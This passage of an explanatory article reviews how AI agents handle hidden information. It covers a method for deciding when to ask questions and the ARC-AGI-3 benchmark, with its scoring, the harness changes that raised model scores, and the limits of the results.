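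Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They compared it with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, letting the model decide whether to ask, and asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold. The method matched or beat the best of these in 18 of 20 conditions, even though they had tuned the simpler rules separately for each condition.

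The table shows Gemini's scores on a mixture of animal guessing and medical diagnosis, where a correct animal guess is worth 1 and a correct diagnosis is worth 10.

| Penalty per question | Best simpler rule | Its score | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Confidence threshold | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Confidence threshold | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Confidence threshold | 2.28 | 1.38 |
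| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

With correct probabilities, the method should do at least as well on average as never asking, so the score of −0.96 suggests that the model overestimated what it would learn. This can happen because the model guesses its new probabilities instead of calculating them with Bayes' rule. If it assigns a probability of 60% to an answer now and would assign 70% after either "yes" or "no", the question seems to add 0.1 although it reveals nothing. Under Bayes' rule, the new probabilities would have to average 60%.

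The method also looks only one question ahead, so an agent using it would never listen in the version of the tiger problem where the agent can stand still. The tests supplied the possible questions and actions in advance, so they don't show whether an agent can think of the right thing to ask.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out an unstated goal in original puzzle games played on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The ARC Prize Foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the prompt that every model receives, which begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The prompt then explains only how to reply with an action. Human testers got no game-specific instructions either. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) also describes players as working out both the rules and the winning conditions from what they see.

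However, the goal isn't completely hidden. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that models see which level they are on after each action. A player therefore knows when it has completed a level, but has to discover what completed it. In the terms used for the household robot, the agent sees its rewards without knowing the reward function, whereas the owner of the jigsaw gives no such signal.

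The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a typical successful human tester finishes a level in h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25%. Later levels count for more, and unfinished levels score 0. In a game with five levels, a model that finished only the first level, using as many actions as the human, would score 6.7%. In March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%.

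The Foundation states that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level, so a typical person may not solve them all. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### Forgetting between moves

Scores then rose quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, nearly four times the previous record, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. The same month, OpenAI found that part of the difficulty came from the *harness*, the program that connects a model to the game. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again at every move.

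OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deleted messages with summaries. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. Losing earlier information causes the same problem in the T-maze, where an agent that forgets the cue can't know which way to turn.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on private games. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the adapted one.

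The model's notes are a form of explicit memory. One note recorded the turn number, the player's coordinates and direction, and what the player was carrying. With the adapted harness, the model used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels.

By November, the best scores were at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. The list gives one score per model and doesn't separate the two harnesses.

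Results from the adapted harness show that current models can discover rules and goals in these games when they keep their reasoning. The standard harness also tests whether a model can write notes that preserve everything important, and GPT-6 Astra, at its highest reasoning setting, scored about 36 points lower with it than with the adapted harness.

High scores may partly reflect practice on similar games. The launch paper warns that a developer could train a model on many imitations of the games, which would raise its score without making it better at anything else. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them but not from practising on similar ones. ARC Prize also notes that the games have predictable rules and fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

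### Which weaknesses may be out of date?

The studies of beliefs, questions and changing goals all used models that newer ones have surpassed. GPT-5.5, the strongest of them, scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness. The studies are therefore weak evidence about what the best agents do now.

Some of these weaknesses are more likely to have lasted than others. An agent that repeatedly ignored what it saw could hardly finish ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people, so severe belief inertia is probably rare in the best models, at least in games like these. Information self-locking comes from rewarding only the final result, and a larger model could develop it too if it used the answers it received poorly at the start of training. ARC-AGI-3 offers no evidence about how agents handle a user's changing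 goals, because users don't change a game's rules for winning.

None of these studies compares a current model with the exact best policy for a small POMDP such as the tiger problem. Such a comparison would need to change the problem's usual numbers, because a model may have memorised the standard rule, which is to listen until one door has two more growls than the other. If growls indicated the tiger's door correctly only 65% of the time, the best policy would be to wait for a lead of five, so a model following the memorised rule would open a door too early.
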